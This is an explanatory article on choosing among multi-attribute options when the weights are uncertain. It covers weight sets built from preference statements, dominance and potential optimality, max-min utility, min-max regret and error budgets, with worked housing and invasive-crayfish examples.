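# Robust choice among multi-attribute options when the weights are uncertain: max-min utility and min-max regret

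## Choosing between options when the trade-offs are uncertain

Robust multi-attribute choice is the study of how to choose among options that score differently on several measures when nobody can say exactly how much each measure should count. It belongs to decision theory and to operations research, which applies mathematical models to practical decisions. Its methods consider a range of possible trade-offs and look for an option that performs acceptably across that range.

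Housing policy in Los Angeles involves such trade-offs. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) reports that over 66,000 people were homeless in the city on any given night, while 22,769 housing units had become available over the previous year. Some policy has to determine who gets a unit. One policy may keep more people from returning to homelessness, while another may do more for groups that the present system serves badly. After talking with officials at the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, Vayanos and colleagues concluded that such officials can choose between two policies but would find it very hard to spell out a full set of preferences.

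### Options, attributes and weights

An *option* is something the decision maker can choose, such as a policy, a treatment or a building site. An *attribute* is a measured property that matters to the choice, and every option has a score on every attribute. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), from the British civil service's Government Analysis Function, recommends scores that typically run from 0 to 100, with 0 for the least desirable level in the range of interest and 100 for the most desirable.

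A *weight* is the number that says how much one unit of an attribute's score adds to an option's utility. The *linear utility* of an option is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xⱼ is the option's score on attribute j and wⱼ is that attribute's weight. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of the options, so analysts commonly fix the scale by using non-negative weights that sum to 1.

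The formula is simple, but it assumes that a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another. It also assumes that the rate at which a person would trade one attribute for another does not depend on the level of a third, a condition known as mutual preferential independence. When people refuse to compare two attributes because "it depends" on something else, the Government Analysis Function advises revising the list of attributes, which is usually easier than moving to a more complicated formula. The zero point of the utility scale is usually arbitrary, so differences in utility are meaningful but ratios are not. For example, an option with a utility of 60 is not twice as good as one with a utility of 30.

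An invented example makes this concrete. A city must choose one of three housing programmes, and its analysts have scored each for effectiveness and for fairness. Programme A scores 100 for effectiveness and 30 for fairness, B scores 45 on both, and C scores 35 and 60. Write w for the weight on effectiveness, so that the weight on fairness is 1 − w. The city has said nothing about its priorities, and w could lie anywhere from 0 to 1. That range is the city's *weight set*, meaning all the weight vectors consistent with what the analysts know of its preferences. (In robust optimisation, where a solution is judged by its worst outcome over a set of possible parameter values, the usual name is "uncertainty set".)

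| Programme | Effectiveness | Fairness | Utility | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 30 + 70w | 44 | 65 | 86 |
| B | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| C | 35 | 60 | 60 − 25w | 55 | 47.5 | 40 |

A leads C by 65 points on effectiveness and trails it by 30 on fairness. They are worth the same when 65w = 30(1 − w), which gives w = 6/19, or about 0.316. C is the best programme when w is lower, and A is when w is higher. A and C are both worth about 52.1 when w = 6/19, and the better of the two is worth more at every other w. B is worth 45 at every w, so it is never best.

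At the crossing point, the city would give up about 2.2 points of effectiveness to gain one point of fairness. It should choose C if it would give up more than that, and A if it would give up less.

### Why the weights are often unknown

It is common for officials to be unable to answer that question. Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg (2012), in *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation*, surveyed the methods for asking people for weights and found the task mentally demanding and open to several biases, with answers that can depend heavily on the method. This may be partly because people do not always have preferences before they are asked. When the choice is unfamiliar or their aims conflict, they may work out what they want while answering, and the wording of the questions can then shape the result.

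People also tend to treat a weight as a measure of how important something is in general, when it is a scaling factor tied to the range of scores among the options. For example, the Government Analysis Function notes that people may give safety a very high weight because it matters, even when the worst and best options hardly differ in safety. It prescribes swing weighting, in which people judge how much the swing from the worst to the best level of each attribute matters. This helps, but Riabacke and colleagues reported that no method had yet solved the problem. In many experiments, people failed to adjust their weights properly when the ranges changed, even under methods that drew attention to the ranges.

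When a group makes the choice, its members can also disagree about the weights. In early 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States, asked the transplant community how a new scoring system for kidneys should weigh eight attributes, including medical urgency, waiting time and having once donated an organ. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that 431 people compared the attributes two at a time on a scale from 1 for equal importance to 9 for extreme importance. The resulting weights varied between demographic groups. Asked to compare a medically urgent patient with a past donor, one participant wrote that the urgent patient needs a transplant "before any other patient", and another that the "Prior Living Donor wins every time".

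Averaging such answers gives a single weight for each attribute, but the average depends on who took part. Transplant hospital professionals made up 65% of the participants, so the plain average leaned towards their view, and Larkin also gave an average that counted six groups equally. Nearly three years later, the kidney committee had ten attributes under five goals, and OPTN (2025) described the work on weights as ongoing. A group that disagrees can instead use a weight set wide enough to include every member's weights.

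Asking people about their trade-offs also takes time. One standard method asks how much of one attribute a person would give up to bring another from its worst level to its best. For n attributes, Riabacke and colleagues count at least n − 1 such judgements, or n(n − 1) if the analyst wants to check all the combinations for consistency. With ten attributes, that means 9 judgements or 90. Vayanos and colleagues have problems with ten or twenty attributes in mind, and they note that surveys usually stop at about ten questions to avoid tiring people. *A Method of Multiattribute Decision Making with Incomplete Information* starts from a similar problem, that a precise utility function for a person or a group requires considerable information that may not be available.

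Asking for more information about the weights is not always worthwhile, either. In *Preference Programming*, Salo and Hämäläinen (2004) modelled a decision maker who bears a cost for more accurate weight information and loses value by choosing on poor information. When accuracy is costly enough, the sum of the cost and the lost value is lowest if the decision maker stops short of complete information. Salo and Hämäläinen also warn that people may distrust the result if they have to give more precise answers than they feel sure of. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) note that users may lack both the ability and the patience to state their full utilities. They argue that in many if not most cases, very partial information about those utilities is enough to find the best option or one close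 to it.

### Unknown weights and unknown outcomes

The uncertainty here is about what the decision maker values, not what the options will do. In the example, the city knows that programme A scores 100 for effectiveness. If it doubted that score, it might settle the doubt with a pilot scheme or better records, but it cannot learn from housing data how much fairness it ought to give up for effectiveness.

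Textbooks give the two problems different names. Multi-attribute value theory treats each option's outcomes as certain. Multi-attribute utility theory allows them to be uncertain, and its practitioners ask people about gambles to learn their attitude to risk. Writers on robust choice often say "utility" even when outcomes are certain, meaning only the weighted sum of scores. A low w in the city's weight set represents a view of what matters that the city may turn out to hold, not an unlucky outcome of the programme.

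The mathematics of the two problems is nevertheless much the same. An analyst who does not know the city's priorities compares options across possible weights, much as a decision maker who does not know tomorrow's weather compares them across possible states of the world. Rules devised for uncertainty about the world can therefore be applied to uncertainty about weights, although the arguments for using them may need to change. Boutilier and colleagues make this point about regret, which they use to measure how much worse off a person could be because an adviser does not know their preferences. They make no claim about the emotion people feel after a bad choice.

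### What the scores settle by themselves

Some comparisons have the same result whatever the weights are. One option *dominates* another when its utility is at least as high for every weight vector in the weight set and higher for at least one. Suppose the city had a fourth programme that scored 40 on both attributes. B would beat it by 5 points at every w, so the city could reject it without asking about priorities. Salo and Hämäläinen point out that such a finding won't need revising later, because further statements about preferences only shrink the weight set.

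None of the three real candidates dominates another, so dominance eliminates none of them. A is ahead of B only when w is above 3/14 (about 0.214), A is ahead of C only when w is above 6/19 (about 0.316), and B is ahead of C only when w is above 0.6. All three thresholds lie inside the weight set.

A second test compares each option with all its rivals at once. An option is *potentially optimal* if it is best for at least one weight vector in the weight set. A and C pass this test, but B fails even though neither A nor C dominates it. C beats B whenever w is below 0.6 and A beats B whenever w is above 0.214, so at least one of them beats B at every w from 0 to 1. *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory* treats both tests for several forms of utility function, including sums with unknown weights. *Dominance and potential optimality in multiple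 criteria decision analysis with imprecise information* (1997) covers them for weighted sums with linear constraints on the weights.

If the city expects to learn w before it chooses, it can drop B, because B is not the best option at any w. If it has to choose first, the case for dropping B is less clear, because B is worth 45 whatever the city's priorities turn out to be, while the values of A and C depend on those priorities. Salo and Hämäläinen describe a method that recommends only potentially optimal options as "rather optimistic" because it excludes options that do reasonably well at every w but are never the best.

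Even without B, A and C would remain, since each is best for some weights. Potential optimality doesn't show how likely those weights are or how much the city would lose by guessing wrong. A is best on 13/19 of the range, roughly 68%, but choosing it for that reason treats every value of w as equally likely, which nothing in the example supports.

A little more information may or may not settle the choice. If the city says that a point of effectiveness is worth at least as much as a point of fairness, w is at least 0.5 and A dominates both B and C. If it says the reverse, w is at most 0.5 and C dominates B, but the choice between A and C stays open.

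### Two rules for choosing anyway

*Max-min utility* selects the option with the highest minimum utility over the weight set. *Min-max regret* selects the option with the smallest maximum regret over the weight set. For given weights, an option's regret is the utility of the best available option minus the utility of that option. The two rules can select different options. On the city's figures, max-min utility selects B and min-max regret selects A.

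Neither rule uses probabilities for the values of w. The main alternative puts a probability distribution on the weights and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Salo and Hämäläinen agree that this approach is conceptually appealing, but add that eliciting a full distribution from people would take a major effort.

Both worst-case rules come from statistics and decision theory. Abraham Wald developed the maximin rule, of which max-min utility is a version, in work that led to his 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions*. Leonard Savage presented the regret rule in 1951. Both rules soon became standard in decision theory, and *Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria* cites discussions of them from the 1950s. This early work dealt with uncertainty about the state of the world. Researchers began to apply minimax regret to a decision system's uncertainty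 about what its user wants only much later, as Boutilier and colleagues noted in 2006.

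## Turning preference statements into a set of possible weights

Both rules require a weight set, which the analyst builds from what people can say about their priorities. In the housing example, the statement that a point of effectiveness is worth at least as much as a point of fairness ruled out every w below 0.5. Each preference statement gives one or more linear inequalities, in which the weights are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added or subtracted. The weight set contains every weight vector that satisfies all of these inequalities.

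### Statements as inequalities

Salo and Hämäläinen describe five kinds of statement that restrict the weights without fixing them. In the examples here, the city weighs four attributes: effectiveness (w₁), fairness (w₂), simplicity (w₃) and speed (w₄).

| Kind of statement | Example | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Effectiveness has at least as much weight as fairness | w₁ ≥ w₂ |
| Ranking with a margin | Its weight is higher by at least 0.1 | w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0.1 |
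| Ranking with a multiple | Its weight is at least twice as high | w₁ ≥ 2w₂ |
| Bounds | Its weight is between 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.2 ≤ w₁ ≤ 0.5 |
| Ranking of differences | Effectiveness exceeds fairness by at least as much as simplicity exceeds speed | w₁ − w₂ ≥ w₃ − w₄ |

People may also prefer to use ratios, for example by saying that fairness matters at least half and at most twice as much as effectiveness. The corresponding constraint, 0.5 ≤ w₂/w₁ ≤ 2, isn't linear because one weight divides another, but multiplying through by w₁ gives two linear inequalities, w₂ ≥ 0.5w₁ and w₂ ≤ 2w₁.

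A person can reveal something about the weights without mentioning them at all, by comparing two options. Write u for the whole weight vector (w₁, …, wₙ), so that u·x is the utility of option x. If someone prefers x to y, then u·x is at least as large as u·y, which means that

u·(x − y) ≥ 0

The analyst knows the scores, so this is another linear inequality in the weights. The weight vectors that give the two options equal value form a plane through the origin (a hyperplane, when there are more than three attributes). The analyst keeps the weights on the side of that plane consistent with the answer and discards the rest. For example, if the city prefers programme A to programme C, x − y is (65, −30), and the analyst keeps every w of at least 6/19.

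Only the difference between the two options' scores matters here, so the analyst can ask about invented options. Comparing a programme scoring 80 and 20 with one scoring 15 and 50 would give the same information as comparing A with C.

Some ordinary statements produce a set of weights that is not convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points can leave the set. One of Salo and Hämäläinen's examples is "the most important attribute is either cost or quality". Suppose speed is the only other attribute. Weights of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45 for cost, quality and speed fit the statement, and so do 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45. The point halfway between them, 0.275, 0.275 and 0.45, does not fit because it makes speed the most important. No single list of linear inequalities describes such a set, but the analyst can split it into a part where cost has the highest weight and a part where quality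 does, and work on each part separately.

### Why the corners matter

Suppose the city has three attributes and will only rank their weights: effectiveness first, then fairness, then simplicity. If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the weight set contains every vector with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ 0. This set is a triangle. At each of its corners, two of the three inequalities hold with equality:

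- w₂ = w₃ and w₃ = 0 give (1, 0, 0).
- w₁ = w₂ and w₃ = 0 give (1/2, 1/2, 0).
- w₁ = w₂ and w₂ = w₃ give (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

Three attributes have six possible orders, so by symmetry the ranking leaves one sixth of the original area.

Every vector in the triangle is a weighted average of the three corners, with shares of w₁ − w₂, 2(w₂ − w₃) and 3w₃, respectively. These shares are never negative, and they sum to 1. For the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), they are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Because utility is linear in the weights, an option's utility at any vector is the same average of its utilities at the corners. An average always lies between the lowest and highest values being averaged, so we can find an option's lowest and highest utilities over the whole set by calculating its utility at the three corners.

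The difference in utility between two options is also linear, so the analyst can test dominance at the corners. If programme P scores 70, 40 and 10 on the three attributes and programme Q scores 55, 45 and 15, their utilities at the corners are 70, 55 and 40 for P, and 55, 50 and about 38.3 for Q. P has the higher utility at all three corners, so it dominates Q, even though Q scores higher on two of the three attributes.

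An option can be potentially optimal without being best at any corner, so checking the corners is not enough. In the original two-attribute example, C is the best programme at the corner w = 0 and A is the best at the corner w = 1. A new programme scoring 65 for effectiveness and 50 for fairness would not be best at either corner, but it would beat all the others for w between 0.25 and about 0.36.

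Some methods turn a ranking into a single set of weights by averaging the corners, which here gives about (0.61, 0.28, 0.11). Salo and Hämäläinen object that these exact weights no longer reflect how little the person said. They also warn against questioning people more thoroughly about some attributes than others. If people were asked little about an attribute, its possible weights may still include values near zero, and an option that does well on it will then look poor in the worst case.

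### From unknown probabilities to unknown weights

Fishburn's *Analysis of Decisions with Incomplete Knowledge of Probabilities* (1965) is an early example of using such inequalities. It considers decision makers who want to maximize expected utility but can't give precise probabilities for the states of the world, and ranks the available strategies as far as inequalities and bounds on the probabilities allow. Weights, like probabilities, are non-negative and sum to 1, so the same algebra applies to them.

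White, Sage and Dozono (1984), in *A model of multiattribute decisionmaking and trade-off weight determination under uncertainty*, allowed both the weights and the scores to be uncertain. Each could lie anywhere in a set, which could represent an interval or an everyday expression of preference. The model also used preferences that people expressed directly between options. Toffano (2020), in *Evaluating sets of multi-attribute alternatives with uncertain preferences*, describes this approach, imprecisely specified multi-attribute utility theory (ISMAUT), as one of the earliest attempts to handle partial information about utility. Allowing both weights and scores to be uncertain makes the computation harder, because utility then multiplies one unknown by another and testing dominance becomes a quadratic problem. Later versions took the scores as given, which made the test linear.

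Two other papers from this period concentrated on unknown weights. Kirkwood and Sarin's *Ranking with Partial Information* (1985) derived conditions under which partial information about the weights is enough to rank two options. It used an algorithm to combine these pairwise results into a partial ranking, and applied the method to materials for containing nuclear waste. Hazen's *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory* (1986) also examined whether a person's earlier statements are consistent with one another, and took its example from a well-known study of where to build a nuclear plant.

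Weber derived the same kind of set differently in *A Method of Multiattribute Decision Making with Incomplete Information* (1985). People judged whole hypothetical options, which the analyst constructed by systematically varying the attributes, and the method found the utility functions consistent with those judgements. People don't have to think about weights directly, but they must rate the options on a scale where the size of the differences is meaningful.

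In Salo and Hämäläinen's PAIRS method, people give a range for the ratio of two weights, and the analyst solves linear programs to find which options dominate others. *Preference Ratios in Multiattribute Evaluation (PRIME)* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 2001) applies ratio ranges to differences in value. For example, a person might judge that going from the worst to the best level of effectiveness is worth two to three times as much as going from the worst to the best level of fairness. This wording makes the range of scores explicit, as swing weighting does.

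### A worked case: removing invasive crayfish

In November 2012, marmorkrebs were found in Sweden. These crayfish reproduce by cloning and threaten native species. By the following spring, nobody knew whether any had survived the winter, and environmental managers had six options, ranging from only informing the public to draining the water and using a biocide. Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021), in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, analysed the choice with four attributes: harm to other species, how long the harm would last, feasibility and cost. They scored each attribute from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

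Edsman, who had more than 30 years' experience in crayfish management, supplied the judgements. The team asked about small departures from a realistic reference outcome, which scored 2 for harm and 3 on everything else. Ordinary swing weighting would have required comparing outcomes with all but one attribute at its worst level, and such combinations are unnatural for this problem. Lowering feasibility from 3 to 1 was the worst of the departures, so the team compared the others with it.

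The questions used gambles. Edsman preferred a certain drop in the harm score, from 2 to 1, to a gamble with a 60% chance of the feasibility drop and a 40% chance of the reference outcome. When the chance of the feasibility drop fell to 35%, he preferred the gamble. The certain drop loses one point of harm, worth w₁, and the feasibility drop loses two points, worth 2w₃. The two answers therefore mean that w₁ is at most 0.60 × 2w₃ and at least 0.35 × 2w₃. With the answers about duration (w₂) and cost (w₄), the inequalities are:

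- 0.7w₃ ≤ w₁ ≤ 1.2w₃
- 0.8w₃ ≤ w₂ ≤ w₃
- 0.04w₃ ≤ w₄ ≤ 0.10w₃

Each line has a lower and an upper limit, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of limits. Scaling each combination to sum to 1 gives the eight corners that Sahlin and colleagues report:

| Corner | Harm to other species | Duration of harm | Feasibility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
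| 3 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

The answers don't determine whether harm or feasibility has the higher weight, but they do establish that cost has very little weight. That is enough to rank some options. Suppose dredging and the biocide would both eradicate the crayfish. Dredging would then score one point better than the biocide on the first three attributes and one point worse on cost. Without information about the weights, neither option would dominate the other, but dredging is ahead by at least 0.92 points at all eight corners.

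The real comparison also depended on whether each method would work. Sahlin and colleagues put the chance of success at 40% to 70% for dredging and 100% for the biocide. They combined the eight corners with ranges for these and other probabilities, and rejected an option only if its highest expected utility was below another option's lowest. This rule makes it hard to reject an option, because the two figures may come from different weights. It still eliminated the biocide and a plan to raise the water's pH, and a finer analysis also eliminated dredging. Removing crayfish by fishing had the highest worst-case expected utility. Doing nothing, which is what the managers had done, also survived the test.

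The study used only as many questions as were needed to set the limits, so the answers had little chance to conflict. Edsman went through the procedure twice, comparing slightly different outcomes each time, and the overall conclusions stayed the same. Sahlin and colleagues found that the gambles were still conceptually difficult for someone new to them, and they recommend using a facilitator.

### Fixing the scale of the weights

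The analyst needs a starting set of possible weights before anyone answers a question. Vayanos and colleagues give three examples, the most familiar of which contains all non-negative weights that sum to 1. Using this set assumes the analyst knows which direction is better on every attribute, so that a higher score never counts against an option. Each corner of the set puts all the weight on a single attribute, so ten attributes give ten corners.

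A second starting set lets every weight lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Bertsimas and O'Hair used this box in 2013, and Vayanos and colleagues suggest it for cases with no prior information. It suits attributes that some people like and others dislike, such as the size of a car. But a box for ten attributes has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners, and one for twenty has more than a million, so listing them becomes impractical. Optimisation methods that work directly on the inequalities don't need to list the corners.

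The box also does not fix the scale of utility. For example, it contains both (0.2, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.4), and the second pair makes every utility four times as large. It also contains the vector of zeros, which gives every option a utility of zero. That vector satisfies u·(x − y) ≥ 0 for every comparison, so no number of answers of this form can raise an option's guaranteed utility above zero.

The third set keeps the limits of −1 and 1 but requires a chosen benchmark option to have a utility of exactly 1. This fixes the scale while still allowing negative weights, but it excludes anyone who would value the benchmark at zero or less. The set is empty if the benchmark's scores are too small. For example, if the city measured its scores from 0 to 1 and took programme B as the benchmark, B would score 0.45 on both attributes, and the maximum weights of 1 would give it a utility of only 0.9. The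 choice of scale can also change which option a worst-case rule selects.

### Allowing for wrong answers

The inequalities so far treat every answer as correct. Suppose the city's true w is 0.2, but an official mistakenly picks A over C. The analyst then discards every w below 0.316, including the true one, and cannot detect the mistake from the remaining set. *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to methods that treat answers as strict constraints.

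Other mistakes can be detected because they produce contradictions. If officials say that they prefer A to C and B to A, the first answer requires w to be at least 0.316 and the second requires it to be at most 0.214, so no w satisfies both.

Vayanos and colleagues handle mistakes with an error budget. In their model, a person's utility for an option is u·x plus a random shock, so a close comparison can go the wrong way. If the person chooses x over y in question k, the analyst concludes only that

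u·(x − y) > −εₖ, with εₖ ≥ 0

If the person is indifferent between the two options in question k, the options' utilities may differ by up to an error εₖ. The analyst keeps a weight vector if the errors needed to reconcile it with all K answers sum to at most Γ, the budget.

The city's two answers conflict. Any w between 0.214 and 0.316 contradicts the first by 30 − 95w points of utility and the second by 70w − 15, for a total of 15 − 25w. With a budget of Γ = 9.5 for this total, the weight set runs from w = 0.22 to w = 0.35. The smallest possible total is about 7.1, so any budget below that leaves the set empty.

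To choose Γ, Vayanos and colleagues suggest assuming that the shocks follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For a desired confidence p that the errors stay within the budget, they give

Γ = 2σ√K · erf⁻¹(2p − 1)

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function for normal probabilities. With ten questions and p = 0.95, Γ is about 7.4σ. Each answer involves two shocks, so if all the shocks are independent, the sum of the K differences has a standard deviation of σ√(2K). The formula matches that figure, although the paper states the standard deviation as 2σ√K.

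A larger problem is that the formula treats the total error as normal, which would let positive and negative errors cancel, but the model requires every εₖ to be non-negative. At p = 0.5 the formula gives Γ = 0, which implies an even chance that no allowance is needed, however noisy the person's answers are. It is safer to treat p as a rough setting than as an exact probability. Analysts will rarely know σ either, so it matters how well the method performs when Γ is wrong.

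The budget's effect also depends on the starting set. If each weight can range from −1 to 1, shrinking all the weights by the same factor shrinks every contradiction too. Any positive budget therefore allows every possible ranking of the options, with weights close enough to zero, so the weight set is never empty. If the weights must sum to 1, they can't shrink this way, and a large enough contradiction excludes them.

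Bertsimas and O'Hair instead cap the number of wrong answers, as Vayanos and colleagues describe. A weight vector stays if it contradicts no more than the permitted number of answers, however large the contradictions. With a cap of one, the city's two conflicting answers leave every w up to 0.214 and every w from 0.316 upwards. The cap excludes the values in between because they contradict both answers, whereas the budget of 9.5 kept nearly all of them because neither contradiction was large. The cap therefore leaves two separate pieces, while the error budget leaves a single convex set. Computing with the cap also requires integer variables to track which answers are wrong.

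Vayanos and colleagues argue that their model is more realistic and less conservative because it allows a wrong answer only when the person slightly prefers one option to the other. This is plausible when mistakes come from close comparisons. But a person who misreads a question or ticks the wrong box can be wrong by a large amount, and a cap on the number of mistakes suits that case better.

Toubia and colleagues (2007) used a probability distribution over the weights, built as a mixture of polyhedra, which are regions bounded by linear inequalities. Vayanos and colleagues object that the number of polyhedra grows exponentially with the number of answers. Ten answers, each right or wrong, allow 1,024 combinations. If every answer has some chance of being wrong, the method makes contradicted weights less likely without excluding them. Max-min utility and min-max regret ignore probabilities,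 so such answers would not affect either criterion unless the analyst first excluded the least likely weights.

Escamocher and colleagues also count mistakes but set no fixed cap. They draw a large random sample of weight vectors, count how many answers each one contradicts, and keep those with the fewest contradictions or within a chosen margin of the fewest, so some weights always remain. Their model assumes that each answer is wrong with the same probability, however close the comparison. If that probability is 10%, a weight vector that disagrees with the true one on ten of the questions should contradict about eight more answers than the true one, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. The true weights usually contradict fewer answers than such a vector, but an unlucky set of mistakes can still exclude them.

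With an error budget or a fixed cap, the analyst may find that no weights fit. The analyst can then raise the allowance, using a linear program to find the smallest Γ that leaves any weights. The analyst can also show people the conflict and ask them to reconsider, as Sahlin and colleagues recommend. Salo and Hämäläinen point out that people may be unwilling to revisit their answers, and that withdrawing some of them can cast doubt on the rest. Software can remove the fewest statements needed to restore consistency, but these may be the ones the person is surest of.

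Salo and Hämäläinen also describe preventing conflicts by showing people what their earlier statements imply before they make a new one. Suppose someone has said that neither attribute A nor attribute B is more than twice as important as the other, and that C is exactly twice as important as B. C must then be between one and four times as important as A. (Salo and Hämäläinen put the upper limit at two, but the statements allow four.) The person has to revise an earlier statement before giving a ratio outside that range.

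## Maximising worst-case utility

With a weight set in hand, the analyst can write max-min utility as an optimisation problem. Let R be the recommendation set, meaning the options from which the final choice may come, and let U be the weight set. The rule chooses x to solve

max over x in R of ( min over u in U of u·x )

Maximising worst-case utility is like playing a game against an imaginary adversary. The decision maker chooses an option, then the adversary, having seen the choice, picks the weights that give that option the lowest utility. Because the adversary responds to each option separately, the weights can differ from one option to another.

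In the housing example, the worst case for programme A puts all the weight on fairness, which makes A worth 30. The worst case for programme C puts all the weight on effectiveness, which makes C worth 35. Programme B is worth 45 whatever the weights, so the rule selects B.

Max-min utility selects B, even though B isn't the best programme at any w, because the rule compares A's value at w = 0 with C's value at w = 1. C leads B by 15 points at w = 0, and A leads B by 55 at w = 1, but the rule takes no account of these gaps.

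### What the rule guarantees

If the city's true w lies in the weight set, B is worth at least 45, and neither A nor C guarantees as much. Another programme could still be worth more than B at the true w, and the guarantee does not limit by how much.

The rule tends to favour options with even scores. If the analyst knows only that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the worst case puts all the weight on an option's weakest attribute, so its worst-case utility is its lowest score. An option that scores 11 on each of ten attributes therefore beats one that scores 100 on nine of them and 10 on the tenth.

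Information about the weights reduces this effect. Suppose the city ranks three attributes by weight, as in the earlier comparison of programmes P (scoring 70, 40 and 10) and Q (55, 45 and 15). Each programme's guarantee is its lowest value at the three corners, which is 40 for P and about 38.3 for Q, so the rule selects P. Without the ranking, the guarantees would be 10 and 15, and the rule would select Q.

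With the starting set that lets every weight run from −1 to 1, the adversary can make any attribute count against an option. In the worst case, each score, positive or negative, lowers the option's utility by its absolute value. The rule therefore prefers options with scores close to zero, and a programme scoring 0 for both effectiveness and fairness would beat A, B and C. Even with non-negative weights, moving the zero point of one attribute's scale can change the choice.

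### Splitting a budget

Suppose the city can divide its budget between A and C, with results in proportion to the shares. If A's share is s, the utility of the split is

s(30 + 70w) + (1 − s)(60 − 25w) = 60 − 30s + (95s − 25)w

When s is 5/19, or about 26%, the term in w disappears and the split is worth about 52.1 whatever w is. A smaller share for A would lower the value at w = 1, and a larger share would lower it at w = 0, so no other split guarantees as much.

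This split beats B by 7.1 points at every w, so B wins only when the city has to choose a single programme. The share doesn't have to be exact, because any share for A between 2/13 (about 15%) and one half is at least as good as B at every w.

A and C are also worth 52.1 each at w = 6/19, where their values cross. If the adversary had to name w before the city chose a programme, it would name 6/19, where the better programme is worth least, and the city would get 52.1. The order of moves matters if the city must pick a single programme, because it gets only 45 by moving first. If it can split the budget, it gets 52.1 either way. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers the general case, in which the option set and the weight set are both convex. Vayanos and colleagues use similar reasoning to show that, when the recommendation set is convex, asking questions first cannot raise the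 worst-case guarantee.

Programmes may have fixed costs that rule out a proportional split. The city could instead draw lots between A and C, giving A a 5/19 chance. Its expected utility would be 52.1 at every w, but it would still run only A or C, with a guarantee of only 30 or 35. The lottery therefore helps only if the city cares about the guarantee before the draw and not after it.

### Axioms for unknown probabilities

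In 1950 Wald wrote that a minimax solution seems "a reasonable solution of the decision problem" when prior probabilities don't exist or the experimenter doesn't know them. Wald minimised the largest loss, which is equivalent to maximising the lowest utility.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived a related rule from axioms, or conditions on a person's preferences. They began with an experiment Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People can win $100 by correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. They don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn with known contents. No single probability for black in the unknown urn explains this, because black and red would each need a probability below one half.

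A set of probabilities does explain it. Suppose someone thinks the unknown urn could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls, and judges each bet by its lowest chance of winning. That chance is 30% for a bet on either colour from the unknown urn and 50% for a bet on either colour from the known urn.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem concerns *acts*, which give a result for each possible state of the world. Three of its axioms are standard: the person can rank all acts consistently, small enough changes in a mixture don't reverse a strict preference, and an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The other two allow for caution:

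- *Certainty-independence*: mixing two acts in the same proportion with a third act doesn't change their order, provided the third act gives the same result in every state.
- *Uncertainty aversion*: if a person is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

A person's preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when, for some utility function and some closed, convex set of probabilities, they rank each act by its lowest expected utility over the set.

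The housing example shows why certainty-independence is limited to constant acts. If attributes are treated as states and weights as probabilities, B corresponds to a constant act because its scores are equal. Max-min utility ranks C above A, by 35 to 30. If the city puts half its budget into B, putting the other half into C guarantees 40 and putting it into A guarantees 37.5, so the order stays the same. If the city puts half into C instead, putting the other half into A guarantees 45, while putting it into C guarantees only 35. The order reverses because A does well where C does badly. The usual independence axiom of expected utility rules out such reversals, and Gilboa and Schmeidler object that it does not account for hedging.

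The algebra carries over to weights, but the argument for caution may not. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem concerns the beliefs of a person who has one settled utility function but doesn't know how likely the states are, whereas the city is unsure what it values. Treating B as constant is also a problem. Its two scores of 45 are equal only because of how the analysts set up the two scales, while $100 in one state is plainly the same result as $100 in another.

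### The same idea for unknown tastes

Other theorems take the probabilities as known and let the utility function vary, so they concern tastes. Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a person to rate each lottery by its lowest expected utility over a set of utility functions. Maccheroni interprets this as the behaviour of a conservative person who has no clear evaluation of the outcomes. As in the theorem about beliefs, a preference for mixtures is central. Cerreia-Vioglio (2009), in *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, links this preference to pessimism and a lack of confidence about how to value outcomes or about one's future tastes.

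The minimum over several utility functions depends on how each one is scaled, since multiplying one by ten can change which one gives the lowest number. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, avoid this problem by converting every evaluation into money. For each utility function, they find the sure amount that is as good as the lottery, and they rate the lottery by the smallest of these amounts. For example, a cautious person who thinks an even chance of $0 or $10,000 is worth between $3,500 and $4,500 would pay at most $3,500 for it.

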